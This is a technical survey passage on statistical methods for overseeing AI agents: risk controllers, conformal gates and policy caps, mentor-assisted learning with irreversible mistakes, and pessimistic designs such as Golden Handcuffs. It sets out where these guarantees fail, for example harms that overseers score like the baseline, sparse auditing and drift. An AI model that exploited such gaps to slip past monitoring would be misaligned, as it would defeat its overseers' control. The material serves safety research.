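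The condition on the scores is stricter than necessary. Overseers can safely give a harmless action the same score as the baseline, but for each harmful action, at least one overseer must give a different score. Suppose that on 10% of tasks the agent proposes a harmful action that has a higher utility than the baseline but gets the same score from every overseer. No value of $\lambda$ can stop it. With a 5% target, $\lambda$ keeps rising, and the violation rate stays at 10% even after the agent chooses the baseline on all other tasks. An operator would notice the problem because $\lambda$ would never settle.

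Ten separate calls to a language model will rarely give two different patches exactly the same ten scores, so random variation alone can keep the penalty above zero. But if a harmful patch's scores differ from the baseline's only through this variation, the penalty may be very small. The safe level is then very high, and the guarantee takes correspondingly long to become informative.

### Why an average cannot guard against a single disaster

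Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, and one of them publishes a hospital's patient records. The agent's average loss is 0.01%, far below any target in the experiments. Lowering the target to 0.01% would not have prevented the leak. With the step size and safe level of the worked example, the correction term still permits eleven violations at the start, and the controller reacts only after a violation has happened. To rule out every violation, the overseer would have to set the target to zero and start at $\bar\lambda$, where the agent only follows the baseline.

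Giving the disaster more weight does not solve the problem, because losses cannot exceed 1. If the disaster has a loss of 1 and an ordinary fault has a loss of 0.001, a 5% target allows one disaster in every 20 actions, or 50 ordinary faults per action.

In the robot simulation, for example, the controller was supposed to keep the robot's average distance from the nearest person at 2 metres or more. With the smallest step size that Lekeufack and colleagues tried, the average was 3.3 metres, but the robot still collided with someone. With larger step sizes it had no collisions, but the theorem does not guarantee this. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) uses the same kind of controller to tighten or relax a robot's collision-avoidance constraints. Its bound also does not limit the number of collisions, only the average error that wrong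 predictions introduce into those constraints.

Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and describe it as a complement to monitoring each action for such risks.

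## Limits on which actions are released and how fast behaviour changes

A controller that becomes stricter after each violation lets the agent act first. An overseer can also start with tight restrictions and relax them only as evidence accumulates. It can do this by withholding any output whose score doesn't give it enough confidence, or by limiting how far a newly trained policy may depart from one already known to be safe.

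### Violations among released outputs

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20, or 2%, are violations. A gate releases 200 of the outputs, including all 20 violations, because the agent happens to be most confident where it is wrong. The violations then make up 10% of released outputs. This share is the *selective risk*. If $A_t$ is 1 when the gate releases output $t$ and 0 otherwise, the selective risk after $T$ rounds is

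$$R_T = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t L_t}{N_T}, \qquad N_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t .$$

In Khosravi and Huo's hospital example, the contract limits the selective risk, which is the share of released answers that are violations, because doctors see only the released answers. Limiting violations among all outputs does not control this risk. Khosravi and Huo tested an earlier method that does this, A-RCPS, on simulated data with a 10% limit. The violation rate among all outputs was 4.2%, but the selective risk was 14.7%.

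The May 2026 paper that introduced Conformal Selective Acting classifies 13 earlier methods by what each one limits, when the limit holds and how the method picks its threshold. None of them has the combination that Conformal Selective Acting was designed to provide. The main types of earlier methods are described below.

| Method | Violations counted among | When the limit holds | Choice of threshold |
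|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Released outputs | Fixed horizon | Set once from past data |
| Adaptive conformal inference | All outputs | Long-run average | Adjusted after each outcome |
| Weighted conformal prediction | All outputs | Each single time | Adjusted as data arrive |
| A-RCPS | All outputs | All times at once | Adjusted as evidence grows |
| Conformal Selective Acting | Released outputs | All times at once | Most permissive threshold certified so far |

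### Certifying a threshold

The gate needs a score for each output, with lower scores meaning more confidence. In the experiments, the model answered each question several times, and the score depended on how many answers disagreed with the majority. The overseer fixes a grid of thresholds in advance (15 in the benchmark tests). A higher threshold releases more outputs.

Each threshold has its own e-process, the running measure of evidence used earlier for alarms. Unlike in an audit, the overseer starts by assuming that the threshold is unsafe, meaning that the outputs it would release are violations at a rate of at least $\alpha$, and looks for evidence that they are not. Every output that the threshold would release multiplies the wealth by

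$$1 - \lambda\,(L_t - \alpha),$$

where $\lambda$ is again the size of a bet. The factor is above 1 for an acceptable output and below 1 for a violation. Outputs that the threshold would withhold leave the wealth unchanged.

The overseer certifies a threshold when that threshold's wealth reaches $2m/\delta$, where $m$ is the number of thresholds. With 15 thresholds and $\delta = 10\%$, the required wealth is 300. The chance of ever certifying any threshold while it is unsafe is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality and a union bound over the thresholds. The gate uses the highest certified threshold and releases nothing until there is one.

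The e-processes require a verdict on every output, including those the gate withholds. If the overseer checked only released outputs, a gate that started closed would never open. A program can meet this requirement for a medical answer by checking it against dosage rules, whether or not a doctor sees it. The requirement is much harder to meet for an agent's action if the harm shows only after the agent has carried it out.

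### How long certification takes

Suppose the limit is 5% and the outputs that a threshold would release are violations 2% of the time. By the same calculation as for audits, the best possible bet reaches 300 after about 470 such outputs, and no other test with the same error limit can be much faster on average. Khosravi and Huo don't assume that the overseer knows the best bet. They use

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha - \text{violation rate so far}}{(1-\alpha)^2},$$

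with a floor of 0 and a cap of $1/(2(1-\alpha))$. In this example $\lambda$ settles at 0.033, whereas the best bet is 0.63, and certification takes about 5,800 outputs. Even a flawless record would take about 2,060.

They call their method rate-optimal because its certification time depends on $\delta$ and on the gap between the true rate and the limit in the same way as the theoretical minimum does. Rate-optimality doesn't restrict the constant factor, which is about 12 here. If the hospital's assistant gave 1,000 answers a week and half of them fell under the threshold, certification would take nearly 12 weeks. Khosravi and Huo shorten the wait by starting the e-processes on labelled data from before deployment.

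### The bound and its assumptions

With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the following holds for every $T$ at once:

$$R_T \;\le\; \alpha + \bar\nu_T + c_1\sqrt{\frac{b_T}{N_T}} + c_2\,\frac{b_T}{N_T}, \qquad b_T = \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln\ln(eN_T + e).$$

Here $\bar\nu_T$ is an allowance for drift, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that the theorem doesn't specify. If $c_1$ were 1, the square-root term alone would be 20 percentage points after 100 releases and 2.2 after 10,000. Some such allowance is unavoidable, because a violation on the first release makes the selective risk 100%. But with this allowance, the theorem doesn't rule out the early cluster of failures that would breach the hospital's contract. The whole statement also holds with only 80% probability when $\delta$ is 10%, as in the benchmark tests.

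The first assumption is that updates are *predictable*, meaning the policy and its scoring rule must be fixed before the verifier judges an output and may change only between rounds. The second is monotone risk, meaning that raising the threshold never makes the mix of released outputs safer. This assumption fails if the model is most confident where it is wrong, as in the opening example.

The third assumption limits drift. In the basic version of the method, certificates are permanent, so if an update raises the violation rate under a certified threshold from 2% to 8%, the gate stays open. A second version cancels all certificates at fixed times and restarts certification. Khosravi and Huo recommend doing this every 1,000 to 2,000 rounds when conditions change moderately. With a 5% limit and their betting rule, certification takes longer than that, so the gate would hardly ever open.

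### Tests on streams of answers

Khosravi and Huo compared ten methods on eight sets of questions from medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. They ran each set ten times at each of six limits from 5% to 30%, which gave 480 streams. They made 160 shifted streams by putting questions in unfavourable orders, such as easy ones first. They also ran five live tests, with 10,300 answers in total, in which they fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers after every 100 questions. The last column of the table covers four of the live tests.

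| Method | Benchmark streams over the limit (of 480) | Shifted streams over the limit (of 160) | Shifted settings with nothing released (of 16) | Live settings within the limit and at least half released (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Conformal risk control | 0 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 142 | 99 | 0 | 1 |

Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the limit in 135 of the shifted streams, as expected, because it controls only a long-run average over all outputs. The fifth live test used competition mathematics problems and a 40% limit. Conformal Selective Acting also stayed within this limit and released 53% of answers. It released only 6% of answers to the hardest problems, and about half of those were correct, compared with 26% of all answers at that level.

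The gate often avoided violations by releasing nothing. With a 5% limit, it released no answers on seven of the eight benchmarks, including all four medical ones, so the hospital in the example would have received none. The exception was school mathematics, where the model's overall error rate was already 5.0%. Half of the 16 shifted settings used medical exam questions with a limit of 5% or 10%, for which the gate released nothing even without a shift. In one live test with a 30% limit, the model's error rate without any gate was 28.5%, already below the limit.

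The counting rules were also lenient. Khosravi and Huo counted violations of the limit only after the first 500 releases. In the live mathematics test, they also added the bound's extra terms to the limit, so a run in which the selective risk reached 57.7% under a 40% limit did not count as a violation. The streams repeated the same questions many times in shuffled order. In the live tests, this mixed answers from earlier and later versions of the model, which probably removed much of the drift. In the mathematics test, where they measured drift, the highest safe threshold fell after three of the seven updates, so a permanent certificate would not have been justified.

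Checking only a sample of outputs slows certification. In a test with a 40% limit on selective risk, checking a random tenth of outputs raised the time to the first certificate from 70 rounds to 705. The final selective risk, averaged over 20 streams, was well below the limit, but six streams exceeded it at some point, compared with one when the verifier checked every output.

All of these were streams of separate questions with verifiable answers, and releasing one answer did not change the next question. But the theorem allows each round to depend on the past, so an overseer could in principle apply the gate to each action in a long run. The gate would still limit only the share of released actions that are violations. At a 5% limit, an agent that takes 10,000 released actions can commit 500 violations.

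### Capping the departure from a safe policy

*Conformal Policy Control*, from March 2026, restricts the policy instead of individual outputs. It starts from a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose violation rate is already within the limit, and a new policy $\pi_t$, which developers may have trained in any way. The agent then acts on a compromise between them,

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi_t(a),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a)\big),$$

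where $\beta$ caps the ratio between the new policy's probability for an action and the safe policy's. The symbol $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a coding agent can change one function, ask a question or rewrite a whole module. Rewrites introduce a vulnerability 30% of the time, and the other actions never do. The safe policy rarely chooses a rewrite, while the new policy usually does.

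| Cap $\beta$ | Change one function | Ask | Rewrite | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 or less (safe policy) | 70% | 28% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 59% | 29% | 12% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 56% | 28% | 17% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 12.0% |
| 35 or more (new policy) | 20% | 10% | 70% | 21.0% |

With a 5% limit, the ideal cap is 3. The developers don't know the values in the last column and don't want to deploy the new policy to find them, but they can estimate them by reweighting the safe policy's record. Suppose the record contains 1,000 actions, including 20 rewrites, six of which caused a violation. At a cap of 3, the agent rewrites 8.3 times as often as the safe policy, so each of those violations counts 8.3 times. The estimated violation rate is $6 \times 8.3 / 1{,}000 = 5\%$.

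Simply choosing the boldest policy whose estimated violation rate looks acceptable would be a mistake, because this favours policies whose estimates are too low by chance. If 20 new policies all had a true violation rate of 8%, and developers estimated each rate from 100 separate actions, there would be a 53% chance that at least one estimate was 3% or lower.

*Conformal Policy Control* handles this with the device that conformal risk control uses for thresholds, counting the next case as a violation in advance. If $w_i$ is the weight of past action $i$ and $w_{\max}$ the largest weight the next action could have, a cap is acceptable when

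$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i + w_{\max} B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}} \le \alpha,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss. In the example, a cap of 3 now gives 5.8%, which is too high. The highest acceptable cap is about 2.5, with a true violation rate of 4.3%. The search begins at the smallest cap, which reproduces the safe policy, and stops at the first one that fails, because a bolder policy is not always a riskier one and a higher cap could pass by luck.

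The agent can choose each action by drawing a proposal from the new policy $\pi_t$ and accepting it with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_t)$, drawing again after each rejection. At a cap of 2.5, this takes about three proposals per action. The developers can change the risk limit later without retraining either policy.

### What the cap guarantees

The theorem limits the expected loss of the agent's next action:

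$$\mathbb{E}[L_t] \;\le\; \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the relative change in the chosen cap when one data point is replaced. With a 5% limit, losses of at most 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 2%, the bound is 6.9%. The bound holds for any finite amount of data, but only at each time separately. The exact weights involve every possible ordering of the data, so the experiments used an approximation that the theorem does not cover.

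An action that the safe policy never takes has a cap of zero for any $\beta$, so the agent can never try it. The theorem excludes this case by requiring every policy to give every action a nonzero probability. Even then, if the safe policy takes an action once in a million steps, its record will probably contain nothing about that action's consequences.

The theorem also assumes that the distribution of situations is fixed, but it changes during a run. To avoid this problem, an overseer could treat a whole run as one action, but then the ratios for each step multiply. If the new policy makes each choice in a 100-step run only 10% more likely than the safe policy does, the ratio for the run is about 13,800. A cap near 3 would make such runs extremely rare.

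The experiments concerned single choices. In one, a learning program selected its own training data from three datasets and kept its rate of forbidden selections at the 20% limit. In another, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulation of protein design. Without a limit, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. These results support using the method to explore efficiently, but the limits are far looser than an operator would accept for harmful actions.

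Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed a related method, high-confidence policy improvement, in 2015. It also reweights past data, but it returns a new policy only if a concentration inequality shows with high probability that the policy meets the requirement. This protects an operator who has one particular dataset, but it requires more evidence. With Hoeffding's inequality and 95% confidence, the 1,000 actions in the example would be enough to certify the safe policy itself, at 4.5%, but not the policy with a cap of 2.5, whose bound is about 32%. Sharper inequalities would give tighter bounds. *Conformal Policy Control* notes that the older method can only accept or reject a policy, whereas a cap can make an unsafe policy acceptable.

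### When the surroundings react to the new policy

Data from an old policy do not represent the data a new policy produces. The gate is therefore applied to the new policy's own outputs, but this requires waiting for enough of them, and the resulting certificates can go out of date. The cap relies on reweighting, which corrects for changes in the agent's choices but not for changes in how people or other agents respond to them. For example, if reviewers check a coding agent's patches less carefully once it becomes more productive, the same kind of patch becomes more dangerous, and ratios of action probabilities do not reflect that change.

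*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) studies this problem for a robot that moves among other robots. The robot predicts where the others will go and keeps a safety margin around each prediction. The researchers set the margin by recording interactions, taking the largest prediction error in each, and applying conformal calibration to those errors. But the robot has no margin during these recordings. Once it uses one, the other robots move differently, and the margin may no longer be right.

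The remedy is to record new interactions with the margin in place, recalibrate, and repeat until the margin stops changing. At that point, the calibration data and the deployed robot's interactions come from the same distribution, so the conformal guarantee applies again. In simulations with two and three robots, success rates were up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods.

Whether the process settles depends on how strongly each side reacts. Let $L_{\text{CP}}$ be the most that the margin can change per unit of change in the robots' movements, and $L_{\text{MPC}}$ the most that the movements can change per unit of change in the margin. Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges to a single stable point if

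$$L_{\text{CP}} \cdot L_{\text{MPC}} < 1 .$$

If the product is 0.5, each correction is at most half the previous one, so a first correction of one metre shrinks below a millimetre after ten more rounds. If the product is above 1, the theorem gives no guarantee, and the margin might swing back and forth indefinitely.

The condition on $L_{\text{CP}}$ can fail even when the robots barely change their behaviour. Binny and Dixit, who measure the change in movements as an average over all interactions, argue that $L_{\text{CP}}$ is at most 1 under mild assumptions. But suppose the largest prediction error is 0.1 metres in 95% of interactions and 1 metre in the rest. The margin for 95% coverage is then 0.1 metres. If the error rises to 1 metre in one more interaction per thousand, the margin jumps to 1 metre, although the average error rises by less than a millimetre. The theorem also assumes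 that each distribution is known exactly, whereas a margin estimated from a limited number of recordings will keep fluctuating slightly.

Each round of recalibration requires new interactions, during which the margin may still be too small. Binny and Dixit could collect these interactions in simulation, where a collision does no damage. Developers of a coding agent would need a test environment in which reviewers and other programs react as they would in real use.

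## Asking an overseer for help when harm cannot be undone

No test environment reproduces every situation that a deployed agent will meet. When the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation, it can ask a *mentor*, an overseer who tells it what to do there. How much this helps depends on whether the agent can recover from the mistakes it still makes. Research on imitation learning, in which an agent learns to act like an expert, mostly deals with recoverable mistakes.

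### Learning from an expert's corrections

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which trains an agent to predict the expert's action at each step of recorded expert runs. Suppose the trained agent picks a wrong action at 0.1% of the steps in such runs. When it acts on its own, one wrong action can lead to a situation missing from the recordings, where another mistake is more likely. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also a mistake. A 100-step run then contains 4.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes. A 200-step run contains 18.8, almost four times as many. In general, if the agent's error rate on the expert's runs is $\epsilon$ and the loss at each step is at most 1, the agent's total loss over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$.

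*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The agent first learns from the expert's runs. It then acts by itself, while the expert records what they would have done in each situation the agent reaches. The agent retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. This teaches the agent what to do after its own mistakes.

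If the agent's error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, the cost of a $T$-step run is at most $uT\epsilon$ higher than the expert's, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For example, if an expert driver can bring a drifting car back to the middle of the road at a cost of 3, an error rate of 0.1% adds at most 0.3 to the cost of a 100-step run. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is $T^2\epsilon$ again. DAgger also requires the agent to actually make its mistakes during training. That did no damage in the racing and platform games that Ross and colleagues used, but if a coding agent deletes a production database, a correction afterwards doesn't undo the deletion.

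*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that recorded runs alone can be much more useful than the $T^2\epsilon$ bound suggests. The paper bounds the chance that the agent departs from the expert anywhere in a run, rather than starting from an error rate per step. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the agent's run matches the expert's until their first disagreement. An agent that departs from the expert in 1% of runs therefore loses, on average, at most 1% of $R$, the most reward a run can give.

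Their agent picks, from a class of $|\Pi|$ policies that includes the expert's, the one that makes the $n$ recorded runs most probable. Language models learn to predict text by the same criterion. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million policies, 10,000 recorded runs and $\delta = 5\%$, this is 1.4% of $R$, regardless of run length. If each step can earn up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows only linearly with length. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method, with or without corrections, can improve on linear growth for every class of policies.

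The result assumes that the policy class contains the expert's policy and does not grow with the length of the run. The second assumption is plausible if one neural network chooses the action at every step. If no policy in the class matches the expert, the gap between the agent's performance and the expert's can again grow with the square of the length. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recorded runs needed can also grow that fast, even with corrections. Corrections still help when the agent has to learn a separate policy for each step, or when the expert's early choices are hard to copy but the agent can easily recover from mistakes in copying them. In experiments, longer runs did not make copying harder in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but they did in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex policy.

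This bound also covers fatal mistakes. If a run earns 1 for avoiding disaster and 0 otherwise, $R$ is 1, and 10,000 recorded runs keep the added chance of disaster per run below 1.4%. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes 1.4 million recorded runs, each as long as the agent's own and from the same distribution of tasks. An agent that works for months in one company's systems has no such collection, because its run happens only once.

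### Why a small average error is not enough

Methods for learning during a single long run usually limit regret, which here means how far the agent falls short of the mentor. As in the safety case based on debate, the bound on total regret over $T$ steps is typically of order $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per step shrinks as the run gets longer. This is a good result if mistakes are recoverable.

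Suppose the regret at each step is an added chance of catastrophe. If total regret is $\sqrt{T}$, it reaches 100 over 10,000 steps, or 1% per step. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is then $0.99^{10{,}000}$, about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. Over a million steps, the added risk per step is only 0.1%, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe is below $10^{-434}$. Controllers that hold an average loss near a target, like Overman and Bayati's, have the same problem.

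Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore change the objective. At each step $t$ the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, whose answer it follows. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the payoffs, and the regret is

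$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\big(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$. If the mentor would survive with probability 99% and the agent survives with probability 97%, the regret is two percentage points.

The aim is for both the expected regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question to approach zero as $T$, the planned length of the run, grows. The algorithm uses $T$ to set how cautious the agent is, so the agent takes less risk at each step when the run is longer. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never learns the payoffs, because getting through a step without a catastrophe doesn't reveal how likely one was.

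The mentor's answer in one situation has to be informative about others, or the agent would have to ask every time. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*:

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert .$$

The action the mentor chose in a similar situation $x'$ is almost as safe in $x$ as the action the mentor would choose in $x$. If $L = 1$ and the two situations are 0.01 apart, reusing the action changes the chance of surviving the step by at most one percentage point.

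### Asking rarely can be fatal

Local generalization is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an algorithm asks for help approaches zero, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1. So in some environments the agent is almost certain not to survive, even though the mentor certainly would. This holds even if the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

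The proof divides the range of inputs into many narrow sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is slightly risky in the middle of the section and safe at its edges, so the risk changes gradually everywhere, as local generalization requires. Because the coin flips are independent, an answer in one section doesn't help predict which action is perfectly safe in the next.

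Suppose there are 10,000 sections, $L$ is 1, and the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it can only guess there. It guesses wrong at about 450,000 steps. A wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving all the wrong guesses is about one in 77,000.

The number of sections must be well above the number of questions and well below the number of steps. With a million sections instead of 10,000, the risk of a wrong guess would be so small that even an agent wrong at every step would have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

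### When the agent can learn what the mentor would do

In this construction, the mentor's policy has no pattern that the agent could learn. The positive theorem assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and has a finite *VC dimension* $d$. For two possible actions, $d$ is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of answers. For example, suppose the mentor allows the agent to delete any file that nobody has opened for more than some number of days, unknown to the agent. No such rule allows the agent to delete one file but forbids it to delete another that has gone unopened for longer, so two files never get every combination of answers, and the VC dimension is 1.

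An adversary could still keep the agent unsure by always presenting a file whose age lies between the oldest one the mentor has protected and the newest one the mentor has let go. The theorem prevents this by requiring *smooth* inputs. No set of inputs may have a probability more than $1/\sigma$ times its probability under a uniform distribution, so with $\sigma = 0.1$, ages in a range covering 1% of the possibilities appear at most 10% of the time. If the inputs can be arbitrary, the class must instead have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that sees every correct answer. Cutoff rules like this one have an infinite Littlestone dimension, so they do not meet this alternative condition.

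The first part of the algorithm is a version of Hedge, a standard learning method that keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. At randomly chosen steps, the agent asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of policies whose actions differ from the mentor's. At other steps, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and considers that policy's action. In the second part, the agent checks whether the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation, and asks the mentor for help if not.

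Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how much risk each one adds. In a run planned for a million steps, with inputs described by one number, the agent might ask at a random 10% of steps and also whenever the overseer has not already recommended its intended action on an input within 0.0001 of the current one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.01 percentage points of risk, for a total of about 1%. Without local generalization, a single mistake could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues show that no agent that asks rarely can avoid all mistakes, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

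For inputs with $n$ dimensions, the theorem gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = O\!\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\, T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}} \log T\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{questions}] = O\!\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}} \Big(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T + D^n\Big)\right),$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two inputs and $O(\cdot)$ leaves out a constant factor. Both the regret and the share of steps with a question approach zero, but the speed depends heavily on $n$. The table shows the powers of $T$ alone for a million steps.

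| Dimensions of the input | Added chance of catastrophe | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |
| 100 | 93% | 97% |

With ten dimensions, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls to 1% only after $10^{84}$ steps. The logarithm, which is about 14 for a million steps, raises the bound on questions above the number of steps even in one dimension. The theorem proves that safe learning is possible in principle, but it doesn't give an operator a useful limit on the number of questions.

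### Runs that the agent's own actions can ruin

The regret in this model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, even if the agent's actions led to them. If the agent locks itself out of a server, for example, it is then compared with a mentor who is locked out too. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the agent's run with the run the mentor would have had from the same starting point.

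The "Heaven or Hell" example shows why the agent needs help in this setting. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent cannot know which is which, and it cannot undo its choice. Under the older comparison, an agent in Hell has no further regret because every action there is equally bad, whereas under the new one its regret grows by up to 1 at every remaining step.

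The proof turns an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one in three stages. The ordinary algorithm sees the correct answer at every step. In the first stage, it learns only from answers at randomly chosen steps, which multiplies the bound on its mistakes by the number of steps per question. The second stage adds the similarity check, so that each remaining mistake does little harm. The third stage shows, without changing the algorithm, that its safety also leads to high reward.

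This last stage works because the agent never observes payoffs, so it behaves the same whatever they are. The safety guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. This lets Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that describe how likely an action is to lead to a particular set of states, such as those in which the backups are gone or the server is out of reach. They conclude that at every step, the agent's chance of being in any such set is close to the mentor's. If the chances never differ by more than 1%, the agent's expected reward per step is also within about 1% of the mentor's.

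Over $T$ steps in an $n$-dimensional space of situations, this algorithm's total regret in reward and its number of questions both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. By this formula, an agent taking a million steps would ask for help on about 3% of them with one dimension and 53% with ten. The number of questions grows with dimension because the agent has to cover the space of situations with answers. Plaut and colleagues suggest that answers recorded before deployment could reduce the number considerably.

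### Agents that weigh theories about the world

An older line of work doesn't use a measure of similarity. The agent starts with a list of theories about how its environment works and gives each one a *prior weight*, the probability it assigns to the theory before seeing any data. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive and asks for help when theories it can't yet rule out predict danger.

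*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound of this kind for environments with traps and no resets. The agent draws a theory at random according to the current weights and acts as if it were true, but a separate routine decides which actions to delegate to an adviser. The adviser must take only safe actions but need not be good at the task. As long as there is some chance that the adviser picks the best action, the agent's performance can approach the best possible, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will match the mentor. However, Kosoy's analysis requires finite numbers of theories, states and actions.

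These methods need the true theory to be on the list, and its prior weight determines how strong the guarantee is. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) makes the connection precise with Ville's inequality. Let $P(i^*)$ be the prior weight of the true theory. The prior weight divided by the current weight behaves like the gambler's wealth in an unfavourable game, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the weight of the true theory never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$. From this follows a limit on the chance that an action causes harm, which holds at all times at once:

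$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \max_i \frac{P(i \mid \text{data})\;\Pr(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)}{\delta\,P(i^*)} .$$

Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, so its weight stays above 0.05%. If a theory with a current weight of 0.01% predicts certain harm from an action, the bound on the chance of harm is at least 20%. If the true theory's prior weight were one in a million, the same calculation would give 2,000, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

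The bound can also be useless after the agent has learned the truth. If the true theory has a weight of 90% and predicts harm with probability 0.1%, the formula gives a bound of 180%. A second version avoids this by considering only theories whose current weight meets a cutoff. As long as the true theory is among them, the chance of harm is no higher than the highest probability any of them predicts. In the example, an overseer could allow the action if every theory with a weight of at least 0.05% predicted harm with probability 0.1% or less. But nobody knows the prior weight of the true theory, so the overseer has to guess where to set the cutoff. If it is too high, it may exclude the true theory, and if it is very low, it includes theories under which almost any action is dangerous.

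### Golden Handcuffs

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses pessimism of this kind to decide when an agent should act. The agent judges its options by the worst case over a set of world models. Cohen and Hutter proved that it eventually performs about as well as its mentor, but they did not prove how soon. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a simpler design with a convergence rate.

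The real environment gives rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long stretch of ordinary rewards, the agent expects them to continue as long as it keeps acting in familiar ways. A new scheme could add little to a reward that is already near the top of the range, and it might lead to $-L$. Whenever the agent's predicted value drops to $-1$ or lower, a mentor takes over for that step. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ from now on, its predicted value is at most $1 - (L+1)p$. With $L = 999$, the mentor therefore takes over if that probability is 0.2% or higher.

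The prior weight $w$ of the true environment determines how often this can happen. If the agent discounts each later reward by a factor $\gamma$, the expected number of such handovers over an unlimited run is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

For $L = 999$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a prior weight of one in a million, the limit is 1.4 million steps. An environment that takes $k$ bits to describe has a prior weight of about $2^{-k}$, so for an environment of 1,000 bits the limit is 69 million steps.

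Mentors also take over at random times, so that the agent can learn from them. A mentor takes over at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and stays in control for a number of steps that grows slowly with $t$. After a million steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, the probability is 1% per step and each takeover lasts 230 steps, so mentors are still in control about 70% of the time. This share falls towards zero, but it takes about a trillion steps to reach 4%.

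The safety theorem concerns events that a computer program can recognise from the record of the run. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises event $E$. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $C$ is a constant, the agent's own policy never triggers $E$ before a mentor does. The agent's prior includes every computable environment. Some of these match everything the agent has seen but pay $-L$ forever once $E$ happens. No data from before $E$ can rule them out, and the simpler the event, the more weight they have. The theorem therefore protects against simple events that nobody has listed in advance. With a larger $L$, one precedent isn't enough to lift the protection. If $L$ is 1,000 times the minimum, the agent's own policy cannot trigger $E$ until it has happened 36 times.

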